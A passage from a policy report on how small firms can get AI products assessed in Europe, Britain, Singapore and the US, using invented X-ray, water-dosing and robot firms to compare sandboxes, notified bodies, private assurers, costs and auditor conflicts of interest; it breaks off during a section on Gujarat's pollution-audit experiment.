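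Supervising a firm closely also takes officials' time. If each project needed half an official's working year, 12 projects would occupy six people, which in some countries might be most of the staff who understand AI. The same authorities have to check products already on sale, including some, like the invented water firm's controller, that no notified body reviews. Supporters say officials learn things in a sandbox that they need for the rest of their work, and the Airlock supports this, since the MHRA's proposals for new guidance came from it. This justifies a small sandbox for unfamiliar cases, but it's a poor reason to spend officials' time on a product whose problems they already understand. Countries with few specialists could also share a sandbox.

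Marcelin worries that firms might choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. The implementing regulation addresses this with common criteria and templates, and all member states must recognise the results. This recognition makes the remaining differences between sandboxes more important, because a lenient authority's report counts in every member state.

The hardest risk to remove is that people will mistake participation for approval. Both the MHRA and the implementing regulation state that it is not approval, but a hospital buyer who sees "tested in the national AI sandbox" in a brochure may never read those statements. The study of the FCA's sandbox adds to this worry because it found signs that the sandbox helped firms partly by reducing what investors didn't know about them, which means investors treated admission as information about quality. The same signal that helps a firm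 raise money could therefore mislead a customer.

Any firm that advertises its participation in a sandbox should have to show the customer the full exit report, including the tests the product failed. A water utility's engineers could then see whether the controller had ever run a pump or had only calculated doses alongside one. This would be better than banning firms from mentioning the sandbox, which would remove the signal instead of making it accurate.

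## Do notified bodies have enough staff and AI expertise?

Notified bodies probably have enough staff for ordinary medical devices currently. It is much less clear whether they have enough people who can judge a machine-learning model, because neither of the two main surveys counts such staff. This matters most to the invented X-ray firm, which can't sell its software in the EU without a notified body's certificate. The invented robot firm probably needs a notified body too, but both surveys cover only medical devices.

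### How long is the queue?

The European Commission has funded a regular survey of every notified body for medical devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), published in July, covers all 53 bodies, with data up to 28 February 2026. By then, the 52 that can certify devices under the MDR had received 31,902 MDR applications since their designation, signed 20,698 agreements with manufacturers, refused 989 applications and issued about 18,000 certificates.

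The difference of nearly 14,000 between applications and certificates is a misleading measure of the queue. The applications include 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate, as well as applications that manufacturers later withdrew or moved to another body. Only about 9,700 of the certificates were first-time ones, and one application can produce several certificates. An unfinished application may also be waiting for the manufacturer to answer a question.

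About 11,200 applications have no signed agreement with a notified body. If changes to existing certificates need no new agreement, then those changes and refused applications account for all but about 500 of these. The estimate is rough because some bodies have altered how they count, but it suggests that few manufacturers are waiting for a body to take them on.

The reasons for refusals support this. A lack of resources at the notified body accounted for 61 of the 232 reasons given in October 2022, according to an earlier round from the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2025), and 30 of 524 by February 2026. The most common reasons in February 2026 were that the device fell outside the body's designation (156) and that the application was incomplete (131). In December 2025, 48 of the 52 bodies were taking new clients, according to the institute's previous round.

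Most of the notified bodies' clients are micro or small firms. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, used data from 41 bodies and counted roughly 12,200 device makers, about 65% of them micro or small. The Commission's survey puts the share at about 60% of the clients whose size is known, although 14 bodies partly estimated the sizes, mostly from staff numbers because they didn't know the clients' turnover. Neither survey shows whether small firms wait longer than large ones.

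### How long does a certificate take?

Both surveys asked how long a new MDR certificate takes.

| Time to a new certificate | Commission: quality system only | Commission: quality system and product | Team-NB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% | 14% |
| 6–12 months | 30% | 8% | 17% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 51% | 48% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 31% | 15% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% | 7% |

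The Commission's percentages are shares of notified bodies, so a body that has issued 20 certificates counts as much as one that has issued 2,000. The figures also leave out bodies that haven't issued the type of certificate in question, including 13 that haven't issued one for a quality system and product together. The Commission counts time from when both sides sign the agreement. About 65% of files reach that point within two months of the application, so the full wait is longer than the table suggests. Team-NB doesn't state on its slide what its percentages are shares of or when it starts counting, so its 48% doesn't necessarily mean that 48% of certificates took 13 to 18 months.

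The column that applies to the invented X-ray firm depends on its device's risk class. If the device is in class IIb, the firm would need a quality-system certificate, and the notified body would review technical files for a sample of the firm's devices. If it is in class III, the firm would also need a product certificate, which usually takes longer to get.

An earlier example assumed that the firm waits four months and spends about €69,000 a month on its other salaries during that time. If it waited 15.5 months, the middle of the most common band, those salaries would total almost €1.1 million.

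In June 2025, 46 notified bodies estimated that manufacturers accounted for an average of 56% of the time between signing and certification, and the bodies for the other 44%, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. Individual estimates of the manufacturer's share ranged from 10% to 80%. The bodies have an interest in attributing delays to their clients, and the survey didn't ask manufacturers for their own estimates. It also defined the body's share as time spent checking documents, so it is unclear whose share includes the time a file waits to be read.

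### Files that arrive incomplete

Notified bodies say that much of the delay comes from poor files. Team-NB (2026) states in its press release on the survey that 65% of submitted MDR files lack half of the information needed. Eglovitch (2026), a trade journalist, repeated this claim in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*.

The chart behind the claim doesn't clearly support it. It sorts answers into bands such as "25–50%" without defining them, and its figures for 2024 are exact fractions of 36, which suggests that they are shares of notified bodies, not of files. The Commission's survey used the same bands for a different measure, the share of submissions that a body could accept without asking for anything more. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 bodies could do so for more than half of their submissions. If Team-NB asked the same question, its 65% means that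 most bodies find most files incomplete. A file would then count as incomplete even if it lacked only one document, far less than half of its contents.

Even on this milder reading, incomplete files are common. Manufacturers also often ask to submit files late. In December 2025, 48 of the 52 notified bodies reported such requests, and 20 of those 48 said the delays affected more than half of their files.

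Files may be incomplete partly because the requirements are unclear. The Commission has found that notified bodies interpret the same rules differently, so a file that satisfies one body may be incomplete for another. Small firms probably have more trouble with this because they usually have nobody who has been through the process before, but the surveys don't break down completeness by firm size.

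### Are notified bodies losing staff?

Team-NB reports that its members' own assessment staff fell by 8% in 2025, from 3,631 to 3,358 full-time equivalents, and their subcontractors fell by 21%. It says notified bodies laid people off and now have "too many resources" because manufacturers are holding back applications until the EU settles its reform of device law. Team-NB's director, Françoise Schlemmer, said some smaller bodies could go bankrupt, according to RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR IVDR revision*.

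The Commission's survey shows a steadier workforce. Between June and December 2025, the assessment staff of all notified bodies barely changed, at about 4,900, which was about 6% higher than in October 2024. The bodies' own staff grew by 4% between June and December, while contractors fell by 11%. The surveys cover different groups, so bodies outside the association may have been hiring while its members cut back. Team-NB also has a reason to stress the losses, because the reform could take work away from its members.

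The total number of staff held steady, but the number with clinical expertise fell from 992 to 854 in the second half of 2025. The X-ray firm needs someone with that expertise to judge whether its evidence shows a benefit to patients, and spare auditors can't make that judgment.

Spare capacity may also disappear quickly. In December 2025, 22 of the 52 bodies said fewer than a quarter of their clients with certificates under the older device directives had moved all their devices to the MDR. Those certificates run out at the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, unless the reform changes the dates. Team-NB says training a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so a body that cuts staff now may be short of them when this work arrives. Some of the demand may never return, though, because more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges, according to a study for the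 Commission cited by Eglovitch.

### What changes on 25 February 2027

From that date, the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) will standardise how notified bodies for medical devices quote prices and set deadlines.

A firm that wants a quotation must describe its device, sites and suppliers, and state its turnover and number of staff. The notified body must then estimate the overall cost, including the typical cost of later audits, with separate figures for the quality system and the technical file. It must also estimate the timeline and possible extra costs. If the cost will rise by more than 10%, the body must say so in advance and explain why. It would therefore have to warn the X-ray firm, which budgeted €25,000 for the review of its file, before the bill passes €27,500. The regulation doesn't cap the final price.

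The body's procedures must also provide for a structured dialogue about technical and regulatory questions, including what the body needs for a quotation. The X-ray firm could use the dialogue to find out whether the body accepts class IIb and whether it sees a problem with test images from four hospitals. An objection at this stage delays the firm by a few weeks, whereas the same objection during the review could delay it by months.

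The regulation then sets a maximum time for each step:

- 30 days to review a complete application and sign the contract
- 120 days to audit the quality system
- 90 days to assess the technical file, normally in parallel with the audit
- 20 days to decide and issue the certificate.

For the X-ray firm, this adds up to 170 days, or 140 after signing. But the notified body can stop the clock when it needs an answer from the firm, up to four times during the audit and four times during the file review, and the regulation doesn't limit how long each pause lasts.

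The table below estimates the effect, starting from a wait of 15.5 months after signing and the average 44/56 split.

| Scenario | Months with the notified body | Months with the firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.8 | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| New limits, firm no faster | 4.6 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| No limits, firm takes half as long | 6.8 | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| New limits, and firm takes half as long | 4.6 | 4.3 | 8.9 |

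On these figures, the limits would save the X-ray firm about two months, or €150,000 in salaries. Preparing a better file and answering questions faster could save it twice as much.

When a firm plans a change such as retraining its model, a notified body will have 30 days to decide whether the change needs further assessment, up to 90 days to do the assessment, and 20 days to update the certificate. If the X-ray firm retrained every three months and each update took the full time allowed, it would have a new version ready before the body had approved the last one. The firm would do better to combine its updates into one or two a year. Renewing a certificate should become easier, because the body will have to focus on what has changed since the last assessment instead of repeating the original one.

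The time limits have two further weaknesses. The audit and file review start the day after signing "unless otherwise agreed", so a busy notified body could ask a small client to accept a later start. If the body misses a deadline, it can't refuse the certificate for that reason, but the firm doesn't automatically receive one either.

Notified bodies will have to publish yearly reports on their timelines and median costs, the first by 30 April 2028, which may put more pressure on slow ones. In December 2025, only 17 of 53 had a system that could produce data on timelines, and only 16 had one for costs.

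The limits don't apply to an assessment if the firm signed its agreement before 25 February 2027. The X-ray firm could apply in December 2026 and sign at the end of February. It would lose little time, because the step before signing often takes up to two months anyway.

### Permission to assess AI

A notified body designated under the MDR isn't automatically competent to apply the AI Act. Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the firms it assesses and to have enough permanent staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data they use and the Act's requirements. It may use outside experts, but its own staff must be able to evaluate their work. An assessor of the X-ray software, for example, should be able to tell whether any test images came from patients who were also in the training data, an overlap that someone trained only in conventional software might miss.

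The European Union's 2026 amendment introduced codes that define what each notified body may assess. One set identifies the product law, another covers three kinds of biometric system, and a third describes the technology, such as systems that process images or text, or generative AI. A body needs both a product code and a technology code to assess the X-ray software.

| Invented firm's product | Product code | Technology code |
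|---|---|---|
| X-ray triage | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, images and video |
| X-ray triage that also drafts notes with a language model | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204 and AIH 0301, generative AI |
| Chlorine controller | None, because the firm does its own assessment | None |
| Robot arm | None, because machinery is outside the Act's main rules | None |

The codes should make it easier to find a suitable assessor, but they also add another way for a firm to choose an unsuitable one. Notified bodies already refuse applications most often because the device falls outside their designation. If the X-ray firm adds a drafting feature that uses a language model after it has signed, its notified body may be able to assess the images but not the language model.

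The amendment also lets a body apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, but only if that product law provides for a joint procedure. A body that already works under several product laws needs only one AI Act designation for all of them. Unless a country decides otherwise, the authority that handles designations under the product law also handles the joint application, which helps in countries that have been slow to set up new AI authorities.

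Existing notified bodies can check the AI Act's requirements for AI systems until they have their own designations under the Act, but only if an authority has already assessed their independence and competence, including their AI staff, under the product law. Many could find this condition hard to meet, because 42 of the 52 had their MDR designation by the end of 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. Authorities could have examined those bodies' knowledge of software at the time, but not their knowledge of the Act's requirements.

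These bodies must apply for their own designation by 28 January 2028. The requirements apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, so an authority that receives an application on the last day has about six months to process it. The law is unclear about what happens if it takes longer. The amendment's preamble describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028, before the requirements apply to any medical device. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. If the preamble's end date holds, a body still waiting for designation in August 2028 couldn't assess the AI part of a new device.

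The MDR is a discouraging precedent. It became law in 2017, but Team-NB's figures show only 18 designated bodies at the end of 2020 and 36 two years later. The surveys' total of 53 covers designations under device law, so it does not show how many bodies may assess AI under the AI Act. A firm can look up each body's current scope in the Commission's online register, the Single Market Compliance Space, before asking for a quotation.

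The robot firm has to search the same register for a body designated under the Machinery Regulation. The designation must cover safety systems with self-evolving behaviour, so experience with ordinary robots is not enough. A body's AI Act designation wouldn't show whether it can assess a learned person detector, because the AI Act has no code for machinery.

### Which shortage matters most?

Adding more notified bodies would probably help least. Most existing ones want clients, and many have little experience, since half of Team-NB's members have issued 68 certificates or fewer under the new device laws. Ten more bodies would spread the same work across more organisations. New bodies would be useful only if they filled a gap, such as a language few bodies work in or a technology few can assess. Learned safety systems for machinery may be such a gap.

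For a firm applying today, the quality of its file is the more urgent problem, and the new dialogue is the most direct way to improve it. Training also helps but reaches few firms. Team-NB's ten sessions on MDR technical files drew people from 444 organisations, while notified bodies have more than 13,000 MDR clients. A template of an acceptable file for a simple AI device would reach more firms, especially if all notified bodies agreed to accept it.

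AI expertise is likely to become a tighter limit than staff numbers by 2028, though the evidence is indirect. Team-NB reports 86 MDR applications and 175 certificates for AI devices, apparently for 2025 alone, since it says that applications had halved. That is an average of about two applications for each of its 41 members. With so few, assessors gain little practice and a body has little reason to hire a specialist. Sharing specialists between bodies would be cheaper than each recruiting its own, although the Act would still require every body to have enough expertise to judge the specialists' work.

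Late standards make the shortage worse, because an assessor with no agreed method has to decide alone whether 139 positive X-rays are enough. That takes more skill, and different bodies may reach different answers. Notified bodies can't fix this themselves, since the standards organisations have to finish the standards and national authorities have to process the designations.

If training takes 12 to 18 months, notified bodies need to start between February and August 2027 to have new AI assessors ready for August 2028. But the EU may still take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct scope, so a body that hires now risks paying for specialists it doesn't need. Public funding for some of the training would reduce that risk, and most of the skills would still be useful under the MDR.

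The Commission could also ask each body how many AI assessors it has. The Commission's survey contract ended on 1 June 2026, and the bodies' yearly reports will cover time and cost but not expertise. Without a new survey, the shortage may become visible only when firms start looking for an assessor.

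## Can private assurance companies fill the gap?

Private companies sell much of the AI testing expertise that small makers lack, often charging by the day, but none of their certificates can replace one from a notified body. The hypothetical water firm doesn't need a notified body, so it has the most to gain from these companies. It would have to choose carefully, because the best-known certificate covers how a company manages AI and doesn't involve testing the product.

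### What each service proves

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, requires a policy, named responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits and regular management reviews. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

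Suppose 5% of the invented X-ray firm's test records contain a serious mistake and the auditor opens ten of them. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten contains a mistake of this kind. The audit also doesn't require anyone to run the software on an X-ray. The organisation chooses what the certificate covers, so the invented robot firm could get certified for the team that builds its customer-service chatbot and leave out the arm. A factory buying the arm should read the scope on the certificate before relying on it.

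Technical testing does examine the product. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, sells a service that assesses an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets. But the buyer still has to interpret the score. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a result on one dataset does not show how uncertain that result is, or how far it applies to a workplace with different data and different human oversight.

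Red teaming shows which attacks worked and which failed in the days the firm paid for. The word "audit" is used loosely. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a survey by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that larger providers tend to audit a system's whole lifecycle and recommend changes, while smaller ones tend to review governance in a more hands-off way. Two quotes for "an AI audit" may therefore cover very different work.

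| Service | What a good result shows about the product | Weight with regulators of devices, machinery and water systems |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Nothing directly | No presumption of conformity under EU law |
| Technical test | How one version performed on one set of data | Evidence in the maker's file |
| Red teaming | Which attacks failed in the time available | Evidence in the maker's file |
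| Audit against a stated rule | Whether the evidence the auditor saw met the rule | Evidence in the maker's file |
| Insurance | That an insurer accepted a limited financial risk | None as proof of safety |

ISO/IEC 42001 adds little legal benefit for a firm that already meets a standard regulators in these sectors use, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices or EN 18286 under the AI Act. A customer may still ask for it.

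Private certification works well for conventional safety components. Companies such as TÜV Rheinland and exida certify that a sensor or relay is suitable for a given safety integrity level, and plant engineers look for these certificates even where the law doesn't require them. The companies can do this because IEC 61508 specifies what to examine. The invented water firm could buy a certified chlorine trip today, but certifiers have no comparable standard for the learned controller beside it.

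### Who checks the certifiers

Any company can issue a certificate, so a buyer also needs to know who checked the issuer. National accreditation bodies check these companies. Britain's is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which sends assessors to watch certifiers at work.

ISO/IEC 42006 gives accreditation bodies a standard for assessing certifiers of AI management systems. It appeared in July 2025, about a year and a half after the standard that those certifiers audit against. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. The main addition concerns certifiers' staff. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that they need specific competence criteria and that the certification market is new.

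In September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI, Intertek and TUV UK, were close to UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and twelve more were in a second group. Any certificate issued before then came from a certifier that UKAS had not yet accredited for this work, although some had accreditation from other countries. A small firm can ask which body accredited its certifier and check the answer at no cost.

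### Insurance tied to testing

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a product, so it has reason to examine the tests closely. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. The maker promises its customers a level of performance, Munich Re studies the model and its test data, and the policy pays if the model falls short. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the American start-up AIUC combines a standard, audits and insurance for AI agents. *One year on* (2026), by the British technology industry association techUK, reports that insurers now consider assurance when deciding on cover, but gives no figures.

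Suppose the invented X-ray firm promises each of its 50 hospitals a refund of €7,500, a quarter of the yearly fee, if the software's sensitivity falls below 85%. A fault in the model would probably affect every hospital at once, so the firm could owe €375,000, a quarter of its turnover. If the insurer puts the chance of this at 4% a year, its expected payout is €15,000 a year, and it will charge more than that. Good independent tests might persuade it that the chance is only 2%, which would halve the expected payout to €7,500. A saving of €7,500 a year would take more than three years to cover the €24,000 cost of 20 days of testing.

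Insurance also works less well for the largest accidents. Ontario's compensation scheme for the Walkerton outbreak paid out more than C$70 million. If the invented water firm's policy pays at most €5 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs €5 million or €50 million. The insurer has a reason to care how likely an accident is, but much less reason to care how many people it would poison.

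No regulator in these sectors treats an insurance policy as evidence of safety. But the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to be able to pay for the harm their devices cause, in proportion to the risk and the size of the firm, and small firms usually do this through insurance. Demand for insurance should grow, because new EU liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 explicitly cover software.

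### How large is the market?

DSIT's 2024 survey found 524 companies supplying AI assurance in Britain. Together they employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services.

| Type of company | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, for which assurance is a sideline | 182 | 35% |
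| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters of AI | 33 | 6% |

A small firm looking for an independent tester would mostly choose from the 84 specialists and the diversified firms. A government study a year earlier counted 17 specialists. Most of the specialists are small, and their main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, so the invented X-ray firm would find more relevant experience than the other two firms would.

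Forecasts for the UK AI assurance market differ widely. DSIT estimated £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued as before, which means about 18% a year. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised this to £18.8 billion by 2035, or about 30% a year, if Britain removes barriers to adopting AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the larger figure for 2030, which would take growth of more than 60% a year. It also cites a projection of up to $276 billion for the global market in 2030.

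Recent counts are harder to find than forecasts. In September 2026 techUK was still quoting the 2024 value, and the government's roadmap gives two counts of assurance firms, 161 and 524, without explaining the difference. None of these numbers measures how many assurers can test a dosing controller.

### Why Britain has not certified its assurers

The roadmap describes three ways to help customers recognise a good assurer. The government could support qualifications for individuals, certify particular methods such as a bias audit, or accredit whole firms. The government chose to start with individuals and judged the market too immature for the other two.

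The roadmap's reasons for not certifying individual assurance methods are mostly sound. Standards for testing AI are new, and a quality mark for one method could suggest that experts agree when they don't. Certified methods are also slow to change, so they could fall behind good practice in AI testing, which changes quickly. Many assurers combine several methods for each client, and the client would learn little about the rest from a certificate for one. The cost would fall hardest on small assurers. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey which found that cybersecurity certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average and was too expensive for many firms.

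The roadmap's evidence that poor tools are on sale is thinner. It cites a World Privacy Forum finding that 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics, but the review covered only 18 tools, so that figure represents seven. Most of the 18 came from governments and international bodies, which makes the finding weak evidence about commercial products.

Progress since then has been slow. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurers need. The consortium has one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards, runs a new Centre for AI Measurement. The centre's contract is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to the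 notice on Find a Tender (2026), and its work includes research focused on highly capable AI systems. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which the roadmap had set at £11 million. If the contract comes out of that sum, little remains for grants to companies.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a faster route, in which the UK's AI Security Institute would help set requirements for assurers, especially those working on critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that meet them. This would give the hypothetical water firm a shortlist of assurers, but the institute's experience is mainly with advanced general models, which fail in different ways from a chlorine controller. UKAS could start with something narrower, such as accrediting laboratories to measure the sensitivity of image classifiers. It already accredits laboratories for specific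 tests, and a narrow scope avoids having to define a good assurer in general.

### Singapore's pairs of testers and deployers

Singapore tried out private assurance services before deciding how to regulate them. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up, launched a pilot that paired 16 specialist testing companies with 17 organisations already using generative AI. The foundation published the lessons that May.

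One deployer, Changi General Hospital, put forward a system that summarises medical reports. Summaries are harder to test than classifiers because a summary can be fluent and almost entirely accurate but still leave out the one finding that changes a patient's treatment. To find that error, a tester needs a clinician to decide which omissions matter. The error would hardly affect the score on a general benchmark for summaries.

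The pilot's main lesson was that deciding what to test took much of the effort. General risk lists were too broad, so each pair had to work out which failures would matter for that organisation and its users. Deployers seldom had suitable test data, so the pairs had to create realistic and awkward cases, often using AI to write them and people to check them. The testers also learned to look at intermediate steps, such as which documents a system retrieved, because they couldn't tell from the final answer alone where an error began. Many used language models as judges and found that they had to check the models' judgments against those of human experts.

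A small firm can use these lessons to save money. If the invented X-ray firm adds a feature that drafts notes, it should list the dangerous errors and collect the test cases before it starts paying testers. A tester who charges €1,200 a day and spends eight days learning what radiologists worry about costs the firm €9,600 before running a test.

The pilot has limits as an example to follow. Its participants volunteered, every application used generative AI, and the published lessons cover method in more detail than the number of faults the testers found. Singapore continued the scheme in July 2025 as a standing sandbox.

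### America's health AI laboratories

An AI model that works at one American hospital may fail at another, and few small hospitals have the staff to find out. Private testers could do this for them. In December 2023, Nigam Shah and colleagues called in the medical journal *JAMA* for a nationwide network of health AI assurance laboratories, in which public and private partners would test models on varied patient data, publish the results and help to monitor models in use. Two of Shah's co-authors were senior federal officials, one at the FDA and the other in charge of health IT policy.

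The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose founders included Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Microsoft and Google, took up the plan. In 2024 it drafted a certification scheme for the laboratories and a standard label, or model card, for health AI products.

The main objection concerned who the founders were. A laboratory needs patient data from several hospitals, and the institutions with the most data also build AI products or invest in them. A 12-person firm like the hypothetical X-ray firm would have to send its software to possible competitors. A rival could learn the product's weaknesses, and could delay or fail it. In 2024 four Republican members of the House of Representatives raised these concerns with the FDA and asked whether such laboratories would let large companies regulate their competitors.

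Supporters could reply that the objection applies more to compulsory laboratories than to voluntary ones, because a biased tester loses business when start-ups can choose among many. But choice protects a small firm only if hospitals accept results from any competent laboratory, and a hospital with no AI staff may well trust only the best-known ones.

The federal officials stepped back from CHAI in 2024, and in October 2025 Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the health department under President Trump, publicly distanced the department from the coalition. CHAI had meanwhile changed course and formed a partnership with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. In September 2025 they published guidance on using AI responsibly, with a voluntary certification to follow. That work covers how a hospital manages AI, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for companies in general, whereas the laboratories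 were supposed to test the products.

The national network described in *JAMA* had not formed by the end of 2025. A laboratory's approval doesn't replace FDA clearance, so the hypothetical X-ray firm would gain only evidence for its application and sales meetings. Europe's testing facilities offer a similar service, partly funded by public money.

### Licensed verifiers, mostly for large models

Another American proposal would give private assurers an official role. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the idea, describes how it would work. A government would set safety goals and license independent verification organisations (IVOs). The IVOs would develop the technical criteria, and AI companies could volunteer to have their products verified.

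Companies need a reason to volunteer, so some versions offer them protection in court. An early version of California's SB 813 did so, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the general idea as giving companies some legal immunity if they prove they follow safety standards. The July list of the bill's provisions from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) includes no such immunity. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot in 2026 with up to five IVOs, and according to Fathom, a verified company gets "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits.

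This reward could help a small firm that can't afford a long lawsuit, but it could also harm the people its product injures. If an IVO never tested the arm around crouching workers, the firm could still use the certificate in court against a worker whom the arm struck while crouching. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Legislators could limit the harm by letting the certificate count only for hazards that the IVO tested.

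California's governor signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 2029, and that only registered auditors may then carry out the audits the laws cover. It also reports that the laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. This suggests that California too may check companies' procedures more than their products.

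Most other proposals concentrate on the largest developers. Illinois requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to undergo independent audits, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. Its *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a federal draft under which a US agency would license IVOs to audit large frontier developers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. The invented X-ray firm's classifier has narrow training data, one kind of output and one use.

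This focus is reasonable because the bills aim at catastrophic risks, which their sponsors expect from a handful of very capable models. No equivalent of the FDA or a machinery inspector oversees those models, and their developers can easily pay an auditor. One audit can also inform thousands of companies that build on the same model.

The same reasoning supports a licensed verifier for the hypothetical water firm, which also has no outside assessor. But a 20-person firm couldn't afford its own auditor. Several water utilities could together pay for one if they agreed to accept the same verifier's report.

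### Can a small firm afford it, and tell good from bad?

Certifiers of AI management systems seldom publish prices, but the international rules for certifying information security under ISO/IEC 27001 give a starting number of audit days for each size of firm. The table assumes that a first AI audit takes the same number of days, that each yearly follow-up takes a third as long, and that a day costs €1,200, an invented price close to the list prices of Belgian testing centres.

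| Invented firm | First audit | Audits over three years | Cost over three years | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, 12 staff | 6 days | 10 days | €12,000 | €1,000 |
| Water, 20 staff | 7 days | 11.7 days | €14,000 | €700 |
| Robot, 30 staff | 8.5 days | 14.2 days | €17,000 | €570 |

The audit fee is affordable, at about €4,000 a year for the invented X-ray firm against a compliance budget of some €171,000. Preparing for the audit costs more, because someone has to write and maintain the procedures. The price difference also gives a small firm the wrong incentive, to choose certification over testing, because €12,000 pays for either three years with a certification logo on its website or ten days of testers trying to make its software miss a collapsed lung.

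Customers could reduce the cost of assurance by agreeing on what evidence they want. The techUK paper introduced in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) argues that reusable evidence from suppliers would cut costs for both sides, since most operators of essential services buy their AI. It also calls on regulators to publish shared expectations for assurance. Until they do, five utilities may each ask the hypothetical water firm for a different audit.

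Judging quality is the harder problem. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists unequal information among the market's four main barriers. Suppose a thorough red team costs €24,000 and is worth €30,000 to a robot firm, while a superficial one just runs a free tool and is worth only the €6,000 it charges. If the firm can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most the average value, €18,000. The thorough team can't work for that, so it leaves the market, and the firm ends up with the superficial one. George Akerlof described this pattern in used-car sales in 1970. DSIT's survey suggests that the AI assurance market is open to the same problem, because only 35% of the business leaders surveyed were familiar with red teaming.

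A firm can check how thorough its testers are by planting faults for them to find. The invented robot firm could plant ten faults in a copy of its software, such as a delay in every hundredth camera frame, without telling the red team. Suppose the team finds six of the ten, along with nine faults that nobody planted. If the unplanted faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the team has found about 60% of them too, so there were about 15 and about six are still undiscovered.

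That estimate is rough. With only ten planted faults, the team's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would leave between one and 25 faults undiscovered. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because engineers can only plant the kinds they have thought of. But if a team finds only one of the ten, the firm has learned from a few hours' preparation that it should hire someone else.

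## Can an assessor be trusted when the firm it assesses pays?

An assessor that depends on its clients for income has a reason to be lenient with them. The strongest experiment on this, with pollution auditors in India, cut false reports by about 80% by changing who chose and paid the auditors. European device law now puts tighter checks on notified bodies, but the firm still chooses and pays its own.

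### How the conflict arises

Suppose the invented X-ray firm asks three notified bodies for quotes, expecting to pay about €25,000 for a review of its file and €9,000 a year for audits. If one body is known for asking fewer questions, choosing it could save the firm months. The other two would lose the work and have a reason to ask fewer questions next time, so standards can slip even if nobody is dishonest.

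A careless assessor may not face consequences for years, if ever. A hospital could take years to notice that the software misses collapsed lungs on images from one type of scanner, and it would probably blame the software rather than the assessor. The patients bear the harm, but they didn't choose the assessor and have no contract with it.

| Step | Notified bodies | Private assurers | Publicly funded facilities |
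|---|---|---|---|
| The firm chooses and pays | Yes | Yes | It chooses, but public money covers part of the price |
| Assessors compete for clients | Yes | Yes, and newcomers need no licence | Weakly, until the funding ends |
| Failures appear late | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Victims are outside the contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Facilities have the weakest conflict of interest because they approve nothing, although they need contracts to show their funders. Notified bodies are more tempted to be lenient with paying clients when they are short of work, and most of those for medical devices were looking for clients at the end of 2025.

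### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But the plants hired the auditors and paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than the 40,000 or so that proper measurements cost at a textile plant, the most common kind.

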